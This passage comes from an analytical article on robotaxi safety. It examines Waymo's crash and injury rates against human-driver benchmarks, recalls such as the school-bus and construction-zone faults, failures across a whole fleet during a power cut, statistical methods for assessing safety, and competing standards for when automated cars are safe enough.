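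The human crash rate combines all human driving in the four cities, although Waymo did over half of its driving in Phoenix. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives almost the same reduction, 67%.

The judgement about what people report matters more. If only the 25 clearly reportable Waymo crashes counted, its rate would be 88% below the human one. The researchers also checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the reportable incidents, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their method probably overstated how many robotaxi crashes reached the police. The percentages don't support that conclusion, because they imply police involvement in about 92 incidents the researchers had left out and about 87 they had counted. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless incidents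 gives about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a reduction of 59%. This probably understates the reduction, since police may be more likely to attend a crash when one of the cars is a robotaxi.

The results varied widely by city. The table shows them alongside Waymo's results for injury crashes to June 2026. Each cell gives Waymo's rate per million miles, then the human rate and the difference.

| Area | IIHS, reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
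|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 v 4.63 (−76%) | 0.25 v 1.33 (−81%) | 0.56 v 1.95 (−71%) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 v 2.40 (−35%) | 0.31 v 1.27 (−76%) | 0.67 v 6.71 (−90%) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 v 4.01 (−71%) | 0.39 v 1.73 (−77%) | 0.86 v 2.49 (−65%) |
| Austin | 3.60 v 3.48 (+4%) | 0 v 1.42 (−100%) | 0.52 v 3.25 (−84%) |

Waymo's Austin result means little because it rests on only 555,000 miles and two reportable crashes through the end of 2024. Human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9 such crashes over the same distance.

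### Why San Francisco looks so different

The 35% and 90% reductions for San Francisco differ partly because they count different kinds of crashes. The 35% figure covers every crash serious enough to report, and most of those injured no one. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's figures give a 76% reduction. The IIHS sample for San Francisco included only five Waymo injury crashes, so the 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 92%, and includes Waymo's own figure.

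Most of the remaining difference comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's human injury-crash rate for San Francisco is 5.3 times the one IIHS used. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, leaving a factor of about 3.6. IIHS took its human rate from the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Waymo's benchmark also gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have more crashes.

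Waymo's rate also differs between the two analyses, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in one and 0.31 in the other. Waymo counts any reported injury, including minor complaints that IIHS would have excluded. The analyses also cover different periods. IIHS used 16 million miles of San Francisco driving to the end of 2024, while Waymo's release covers 82 million to mid-2026.

Government data show a 29% jump in human driving in the San Francisco area in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in the state's reporting. If the mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's crash rate for 2024 would have been 46% below the human rate instead of 31%. In Phoenix, recorded human mileage fell that year, which favoured Waymo. The researchers found that these shifts made little difference to their overall result.

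Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars use, so its figure for injuries in San Francisco is probably closer to the truth. But a factor of 3.6 is a large effect for one adjustment. An outside group could check the adjustment, since Waymo publishes the human crashes, human mileage and its own mileage for each small area of the map.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses the outcomes, builds the benchmark, supplies the mileage and writes the crash reports. This gives it many chances to favour itself, and even the IIHS study relied on its mileage and reports. Companies have misreported crashes before. In 2024, Cruise settled with NHTSA after failing to report fully on the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Lin and colleagues note that the company being assessed has the most complete data but also an interest in the result. They recommend open methods and, where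 feasible, independent replication.

Waymo is unlikely to have concealed enough crashes to erase the result. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, it would have to have left out more than 500 injury crashes to bring its true rate up to the human one. Nearly all of these would have involved other people, since collisions with nobody else are rare in its record, and failing to report them would break a federal order. Smaller biases, such as a slightly high benchmark, are more plausible, and they would change the size of the reduction more than its direction.

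According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of overall results can serve as public relations, playing down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. He has a point, because a robotaxi that blocks a street for half an hour doesn't affect any of the injury rates above.

Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo had riders. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Waymo's reduction would then have been 66% instead of 75%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both Waymo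 and human drivers.

Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. One can also count empty cars as a real benefit, since fewer people are exposed to harm, but Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel this benefit if they add traffic.

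Whether robotaxis increase the number of crashes depends on how much human driving each robotaxi mile replaces. Waymo's calculation that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its service increased the number of crashes is therefore wrong. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, a robotaxi could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaces before injury crashes increased. Waymo's California cars drive about 1.9 miles for each mile with a rider, well below that limit. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train trip replaces no human driving, so all of its crash risk is added.

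Excluding freeways from the benchmark is fair for comparing crash rates on surface streets. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile, so including them only in the human data would have put Waymo at a disadvantage. But the exclusion leaves out a large part of ordinary driving. In the cities and years that IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and its record on city streets doesn't establish how safe its cars are at freeway speeds.

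The average driver's crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing Waymo with that average measures what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mile of today's driving, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Researchers can't calculate that person's crash rate from public data, because no public data set records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo instead uses a model of an attentive driver in simulation.

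Professional drivers are another possible standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated fleets in San Francisco with Uber drivers and with other estimates for human ride-hailing. Automated cars with a human supervisor crashed at about the same rate as the Uber drivers. The crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars was below the human benchmark, while the rate for Cruise's was well above it. The result is encouraging for Waymo, but the study dates from early in Waymo's expansion.

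A large overall reduction can also hide types of crash in which the cars improve little. Waymo's results for injury crashes to June 2026 differ a good deal by type:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
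| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the injury crashes in the benchmark but 48% of Waymo's. In most of Waymo's, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. IIHS found that Waymo's cars struck another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were struck from behind only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and its interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase.

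The drivers behind are not necessarily to blame for all of these crashes, since a robotaxi can also cause one by braking needlessly. In the IIHS study's 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes, across all companies, the automated car struck another vehicle in three but was or may have been the main contributor in seven, so it may have helped cause at least four crashes without striking another vehicle. Waymo's total of 88 is still about half of what human drivers would have had, so if its cars brake needlessly, other improvements outweigh the effect on injuries.

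The two analyses seem to disagree about cyclists. IIHS found a crash rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but that figure comes from three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Federal reports also include very minor contacts with cyclists that police records tend to miss. Waymo's later result, nine injury crashes compared with 65 expected from the benchmark, is much stronger evidence. For head-on crashes, Waymo has had nine in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant.

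### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

These results do not apply to other companies, because the safety of a driverless car depends on the quality of its driving system. Cruise operated driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, under the same state rules, and had a much higher crash rate.

Waymo is the only company in the United States that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most other operators. Zoox, for example, had 10 of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable. Its crash rate would be far worse than that of human drivers if it drove a million miles in the period studied, but far better if it drove ten million. None of the ten crashes happened in driverless operation, so they are not evidence of how safely Zoox's cars drive without a human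 aboard.

The federal database includes Tesla's crashes, but they can't be used to calculate a crash rate without the company's driverless mileage. The number of crashes per registered car would depend on how much the cars are driven and whether a person is supervising them, as well as on how safe they are.

Some researchers work around the missing mileage by comparing the types of crash instead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports, using driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. If a fleet avoids intersection crashes especially well, those crashes make up a smaller share of its total. The study's findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree with Waymo's. But a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so the method can't show how often its cars crash.

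Baidu publishes the distance its Apollo Go cars have driven, but the matching crash data is missing, as the American reporting order does not cover crashes in China. Even a full crash count would need a benchmark based on Chinese police data and Chinese streets, since comparing the cars with drivers in Phoenix would reveal little about their safety in Wuhan.

In the United States, Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also want one clear record per crash, with standard codes for damage and injury, because reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has warned that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

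## Why past miles may not predict future safety

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026. Anyone who expects the same rate over the next hundred million miles assumes that the system won't change, that the cars will drive in similar conditions, and that crashes will remain independent of one another. Two recalls and a power cut in San Francisco give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

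### New software

Waymo's comparison with human drivers pools every version of its hardware and software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool versions, and even manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far. But passengers next month will ride with a new release, and a pooled average can hide a bad release. Suppose one release had doubled the injury-crash rate for 20 million miles before engineers replaced it. It would have added about 13 crashes to Waymo's 183, and the reduction relative to human drivers would have been 81% instead of 82%.

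Judging each release on its own crashes works only for large changes in safety. Detecting a doubling of the injury-crash rate with 95% confidence and 80% power would take about 12 million miles, or three weeks of driving at Waymo's mid-2026 pace. Detecting a 20% increase would take roughly 250 million miles, nearly as many as the fleet has ever driven. For crashes with a serious injury or death, detecting even a doubling of the rate would take more than 700 million miles.

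Waymo replies that it evaluates each new configuration before release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations, rather than approving it based on the crash record. It later uses the crash record to check whether those evaluations work. That answers the objection to pooling miles from different releases, but confidence in the next release then depends on the evaluations, which outsiders can inspect much less easily than crash counts.

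Some researchers model the effect of updates. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. These models estimate how the failure rate changes as engineers find and fix faults. The researchers counted disengagements, when the human driver took over, as failures. A trend across many updates can't rule out that the next one will introduce a new fault.

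### The school-bus fault

A Waymo software update introduced a new fault in August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car that had stopped for a school bus could now wrongly register itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The old feature caused this behaviour only in combination with the new prediction method.

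Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix before the next scheduled release, and all 3,067 affected systems had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The fault was therefore active across the fleet for about two months without causing a recorded crash. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the document opening the case, NHTSA investigators judged that other incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka,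 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses.

Violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students, and its software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, but nobody was hurt.

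This violation had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall, because the car stopped correctly and a person then gave it the wrong answer. The safety record measures a system that includes remote staff, their training and their screens, any of which can change while the software stays the same. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did.

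In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026), the agency found that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### New roads and weather

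A crash rate depends partly on where and in what conditions the cars drove. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, and freeway driving turned out to involve problems that had not shown up in city driving.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of planned closures. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

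Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 systems. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Hubbard dates the return to the end of July, so the service may have resumed in stages.

The cars had begun meeting a situation they handled badly. As far as the filing shows, no particular release introduced the fault. Waymo's April measures didn't prevent the May events, perhaps because the measures dealt mainly with planned closures. Flooded roads caused a similar problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo reported that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, even if the water was too deep to drive through.

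The crash record includes little driving on snow, since Waymo says the cities it covers get no significant amount. Denver, where Waymo was preparing a driverless service in July, gets a lot of snow. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of a city's miles are on snow and the cars crash ten times as often on snow, the overall crash rate is 45% higher than on clear roads. Waymo could avoid this by excluding snow from the operational design domain. The existing record would then be more relevant, but the service would stop whenever it snowed.

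### New cities

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* measures how well a crash record from some cities predicts crashes in another. It uses 648 crashes, including minor ones, reported to NHTSA from June 2025 to April 2026, and about 116 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It fits a model to three of the cities and compares the model's prediction for the fourth with what happened there.

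A single average rate predicts a city's crashes poorly. The other three cities together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had 345 crashes over its mileage, but it had 134. Chance would typically move such a count by only about 19. Models that allow each city its own rate predict much better, mainly because they allow for more uncertainty. Four cities were too few to show whether giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic also helps. The study's simulations suggest that about twelve would be needed.

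The prediction intervals for cities with no record are very wide. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The central estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also suspiciously low, since the lowest rate in the four cities with records is 2.9. The likely reason is that the model attributes much of the observed crash rate to the software version that most of the cars run, and the predictions seem to omit this effect. Including it would multiply the central estimates by about six, to between 4 and 7, in line with the cities with records.

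The mileage figures for each city are also rough. The study divides total miles among cities according to their share of all miles driven to the end of 2025, which undercounts recent miles in new, fast-growing markets. This probably inflates Austin's rate of 10.2, the highest of the four. Waymo's injury-crash rates vary much less from city to city, so injury records may transfer to other cities better than records of minor collisions, though this conclusion is tentative with so few cities.

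### One flaw in many cars

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, as seven cars in the Bay Area did. The usual confidence intervals assume independence, so they are too narrow for these cars.

The two groups of construction-zone events in the recall filing involved one, five and seven cars on three separate days, for a total of 13. If the 13 events were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be √13, or 3.6. If the events on each day shared a cause, it would be √(1² + 5² + 7²), or 8.7. The average rate is the same in both cases, but the uncertainty is 2.4 times as large if the events on each day shared a cause.

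When a flaw arrives with an update, the number of updates can matter more than the number of miles. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes 50 cars crash before anyone can intervene. A company that sends out 20 releases has an 82% chance of never seeing such a flaw, and its record might be clean over hundreds of millions of miles. But 20 clean releases show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a flaw is below 14% per release.

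Cars can also fail together because they depend on the same people. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote agent a request for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that they backed up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

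A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. If 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, the agents receive 500 requests an hour, and twenty agents who take 30 seconds per request can handle 2,400. If a power cut makes each car request help three times an hour, 3,000 requests arrive every hour and the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits 15 minutes. Stopped cars then cause traffic jams, which may lead to more requests. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first.

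Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to continue. In over 96% of them, the car then drove away by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which is consistent with that percentage. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

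Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but the delay affected people waiting for the ambulance either way. Waymo's crash statistics include collisions with its stationary cars, but not harm from a delayed ambulance. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, argues that systemic risk rises with the number of vehicles and wants emergency-planning requirements to rise with it. A rate per mile from a small fleet would be a poor guide to this risk, because a few dozen cars would probably never have overwhelmed the agents.

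### Starting from a cautious belief

The zero-event bound leaves out what engineers already know about a system from its design and tests. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor first states how probable each possible crash rate seems, called the prior, and then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and using a convenient mathematical curve instead may introduce optimism that the assessor never intended.

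Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, requires much less from the assessor, who states one modest belief, such as "I am 90% sure that this fleet's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate". Many priors are consistent with that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim being tested, and updates it.

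Suppose the claim is that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, and the fleet has driven n miles without a death. The least favourable prior puts the assessor's 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. Cars there fail the claim by the smallest possible margin, so they are the unsafe cars most likely to have got through n miles without a death. With θ for the strength of the belief, G for the good rate and H for the human rate, the confidence in the claim after n miles is at least

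θe^(−Gn) / (θe^(−Gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Hn))

To reach confidence C, the fleet therefore has to drive

n = ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (H − G)

Take H as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate Kalra and Paddock used, and G as a tenth of that. After 76 million miles without a death, a car at the good rate had a 92% chance of getting that far, and a car just above the human rate had a 44% chance. Multiplying these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.828 and 0.044, so the good cars now account for 95% of the total. The distance depends heavily on the initial belief:

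| Belief that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

The zero-event bound requires 275 million event-free miles. A strong prior belief that the vehicle is safe removes most of that distance, though a weak one doesn't reduce it. If the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the vehicle's rate is a hundred times lower than the human rate, the distance falls to 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the same figure and compares it with 275 million.

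The method's weakness is that it doesn't test whether the assessor's prior belief is justified. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no miles at all. The method does prevent the assessor from overstating what follows from that belief, but someone still has to defend the 90% with evidence about the design and the tests.

The method requires many more miles after a death. If the assessor also assumes that no car could be more than a hundred times safer than human drivers, one death raises the required distance in the 90% example from 76 million to 496 million miles. The equivalent classical figure is 435 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds that, for a fleet with 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. That many deaths would be strong evidence that the original belief was wrong, and a sensible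 assessor would probably abandon it instead of requiring the extra miles.

### Replacing the system and growing in stages

The same group has studied what happens when a developer replaces a system with one it believes to be better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-better One* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues showed that assuming the new version is at least as good as the old one and starting from the same prior can give too much confidence, even if the new version is certain to be better.

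Improving an automated driving system can make it harder to detect that the system is still inadequate. Suppose an assessor thinks the old version is equally likely to have a tenth of the human death rate or three times the human rate. If it drives 100 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 96% confident that it has the lower rate, because a system with the higher rate would very rarely get that far. Now suppose an update leaves the lower rate unchanged but reduces the higher rate to just above the human rate. The new version is at least as safe as the old one in either case, but the same clean record supports only 73% confidence that it has the lower rate, because a system just worse than human drivers has a 34% chance of driving that far without a death.

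*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) examines whether a company can reasonably start with a few cars and use each accident-free period to justify more driving in the next. It concludes that the company can, provided it claims only a good chance of getting through the next period without an accident, and not that it has established the long-run accident rate.

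A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system is so safe that it will almost certainly have no fatal crash during the whole programme, and makes no assumption about the other 10%. Before any driving, the assessor can promise only a 90% chance of getting through the first stage. If that stage passes without a fatal crash, the chance of getting through the next one depends on its length:

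| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of no fatal crash |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the distance already driven | 99.6% |
| The same distance again | 97.4% |
| Ten times the distance | 92.7% |

An extremely dangerous system would probably have crashed already, and an extremely safe one is unlikely to crash at all, so the worst case for a second stage of equal length is a system that had about an even chance of surviving the first. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started without such a belief, could expect only a 50% chance of the system surviving the second stage. Most of the 97.4% therefore comes from the initial belief, and the rest comes from the first stage.

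Under this calculation, it is better to grow in modest steps, because a tenfold jump loses most of the benefit of the first stage. The calculation also applies only if the system and its conditions stay the same between stages, but robotaxi companies often add cars, change the software and open new roads within a few months. To get the full benefit of a clean stage, a company would have to expand the fleet first, on the same roads and with the same software release.

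## Whether being safer than the average driver is enough

A company that expands in careful stages still has to decide what crash rate is low enough to start with. The obvious minimum is a rate below the average human driver's. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known argument against requiring much more than that, estimating how many lives would be lost by waiting for better cars.

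### The case for early release

In 2017, Kalra and Groves compared three policies, which would let consumers use automated cars once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. They tested each policy in 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved, how fast people adopted them, how much more people drove and whether human-driven cars also became safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes their finding that, in the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the others in nearly all conditions. In the long term, it saved more lives in every condition, often more than half a million more.

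Two of these futures appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017):

| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020, 10% safer than average | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In a rough calculation, American road deaths stay at 37,000 a year, and adoption and safety rise in straight lines. Multiplying each year's deaths by the automated share of miles and the reduction in risk gives about 780,000 lives saved with early release and about 400,000 with delayed release. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because Americans drive more in RAND's scenario, but the ratio is almost the same. Only about 53,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving, so the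 10% advantage at launch contributes very little. Nearly all the benefit comes from having many very safe cars on the road sooner.

The result therefore depends on how the cars become safe. Kalra and Groves assumed that they improve largely by driving, so holding them back also delays the improvement. If testing alone could have made the cars 90% safer by 2025, releasing them then would save about 800,000 lives in the rough calculation, slightly more than releasing them in 2020. This assumes the quicker adoption of the delayed scenario. *The Enemy of Good*, RAND's full report, allows for this exception, saying that waiting does not necessarily lead to more deaths if the cars can improve quickly without wide deployment. Waymo's experience partly supports this, since it reached the low injury rate it reports with only a few thousand cars, though it did need years of driverless service.

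The other weak point is public reaction. Suppose a terrible crash in 2025 led to a ten-year ban, after which adoption started again from zero at its earlier slow pace. The total would fall to about 410,000 lives, and early release would lose almost its whole advantage even though the cars came back 90% safer. Kalra herself said the right answer was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.)

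### Which drivers the cars replace

One reason to ask for more is that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In an invented example, impaired drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as sober drivers. If sober drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. A car 10% safer than average would have 1.71 crashes per million miles, 71% more than a sober driver. It would have to be about 47% safer than average to match a sober driver.

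A car that crashes 10% less often than the average driver would reduce crashes by 10% if it replaced all kinds of driving equally, even though sober drivers crash less often than it does. The actual effect depends on who switches. The car would increase crashes if only sober people gave up driving, but if it mostly carried people home from bars, it would prevent far more than 10%. A robotaxi service could plausibly attract a good share of the people going home from bars, though a company can't count on that without evidence about its riders.

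*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions two stricter targets: comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers, and having no crashes for which the car is at fault. The first would, in principle, stop impaired drivers from raising the crash rate the car has to beat, but nobody has measured the crash rate of unimpaired drivers.

### Fewer injuries, but not for everyone

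A lower total can also hide an increase for one group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine automated cars that halve road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. Koopman is the safety specialist who has criticised Waymo's overall figures, and William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. A milder version, with invented injury figures for one city, looks like this:

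| People injured in a year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 850 | 275 | −68% |
| Pedestrians | 150 | 225 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |

Someone who travels in the typical mix of ways is half as likely to be hurt as before, but someone who only walks is 50% more likely to be hurt and gets nothing in return. A person breaks even if walking made up 57.5% of their original risk. Children, and people too poor to ride, are more likely than others to be above that share.

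Rejecting these cars would spare 75 pedestrians a year, but 575 more people in vehicles would be hurt. That is a serious objection to rejecting them if the only options are these cars or none, but there are usually others. A regulator could approve the cars on condition that they slow down around pedestrians until pedestrian injuries are back below 150, and this would probably keep most of the benefit. To check this, the cars would have to drive more, because pedestrians are 15% of the injured in the example, and detecting a change in their injury rate takes nearly seven times as many miles as detecting the same percentage change in the total.

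In Waymo's published record, injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen by more than the total, so the example does not describe Waymo's cars. Other kinds of shifted risk are harder to measure. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which, according to the San Francisco fire department, robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Eleven were around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Nobody has definitively shown that any of the incidents harmed a person. The Tenderloin also has some of the heaviest emergency traffic in the country, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge, so the cluster may only reflect that traffic.

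### A good record and a careless act

A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone is liable even after thirty years of clean driving. Koopman and Widen apply the same reasoning to software. They imagine a study showing that cars that roll through stop signs at empty junctions have fewer rear-end collisions, and so fewer crashes overall. A company that programmed its cars to do this would still be automating a traffic violation. If one of them hit a pedestrian its sensors had missed, the company could hardly defend itself by pointing to the rear-end collisions it had prevented.

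One could argue in response that negligence law was designed for individuals, whose lapses are separate events. A fleet's lapses follow from one design, and a design that causes a few crashes of one kind but prevents many of another may be the best available. Punishing each bad outcome could lead a company to keep its cars off the road, leaving more people to rely on human drivers. This concern is reasonable where the trade-off is unavoidable, but much weaker where the company could fix the behaviour and keep the cars running, as with stop signs.

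American regulators already assess particular behaviours separately from a vehicle's average safety. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA looks for defects linked to a pattern of harm and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk. The agency's new inquiry into Waymo, which covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2026), concerns repeated violations around school buses, and the company's low injury rate doesn't resolve it.

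### If the early estimate is wrong

Before launch, a developer can only estimate how much safer a car is than human drivers, and the estimate has an error. Suppose the standard deviation of that error is 20% of the human crash rate, and a car passes if its estimated crash rate is at least 10% below the human rate. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then have a 31% chance of passing. If the developer tried three such releases and evaluated each independently, there would be a 67% chance that at least one passed. Requiring an estimate at least 33% below the human rate would cut the chance for a single release to 5%.

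Even someone who thinks that beating the average is morally enough has reason to want a margin above it, as protection against mistakes. Kalra and Groves noted that there was no accepted way to tell whether a particular model had reached whatever threshold policymakers chose.

Supporters of early release can reply that a small fleet exposes few people, and that the company can withdraw the cars if the estimate proves wrong. This argument works for common crashes but poorly for deaths. Koopman and Widen add that a car may face a very large number of extremely rare hazards, so fixing the ones it has already met may remove little of the risk.

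### Four standards and their verdicts

Engineers, ethicists and lawmakers have proposed several definitions of "safe enough".

*Positive risk balance* means the car causes less harm overall than human drivers would. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving adopted it in 2017. The commission also proposed other restrictions, including a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen complain that the industry usually mentions only the risk balance.

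The aim of the main automotive standards is *absence of unreasonable risk*. In practice, carmakers list the hazards, reduce the risk from each one to a level society would accept, and then call the vehicle safe. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, has no explicit requirement to add up the risks from all the hazards. If each of thirty hazards caused 5% as many injuries as human drivers cause in total, together they would cause 50% more injuries than human drivers do.

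*As low as reasonably practicable*, a principle from British health and safety law, requires a company to keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth, even if its cars are already safer than human drivers. On its own, the principle could also permit a car that is less safe than human drivers if nobody could improve it at a reasonable cost, so regulators normally combine it with an upper limit on risk.

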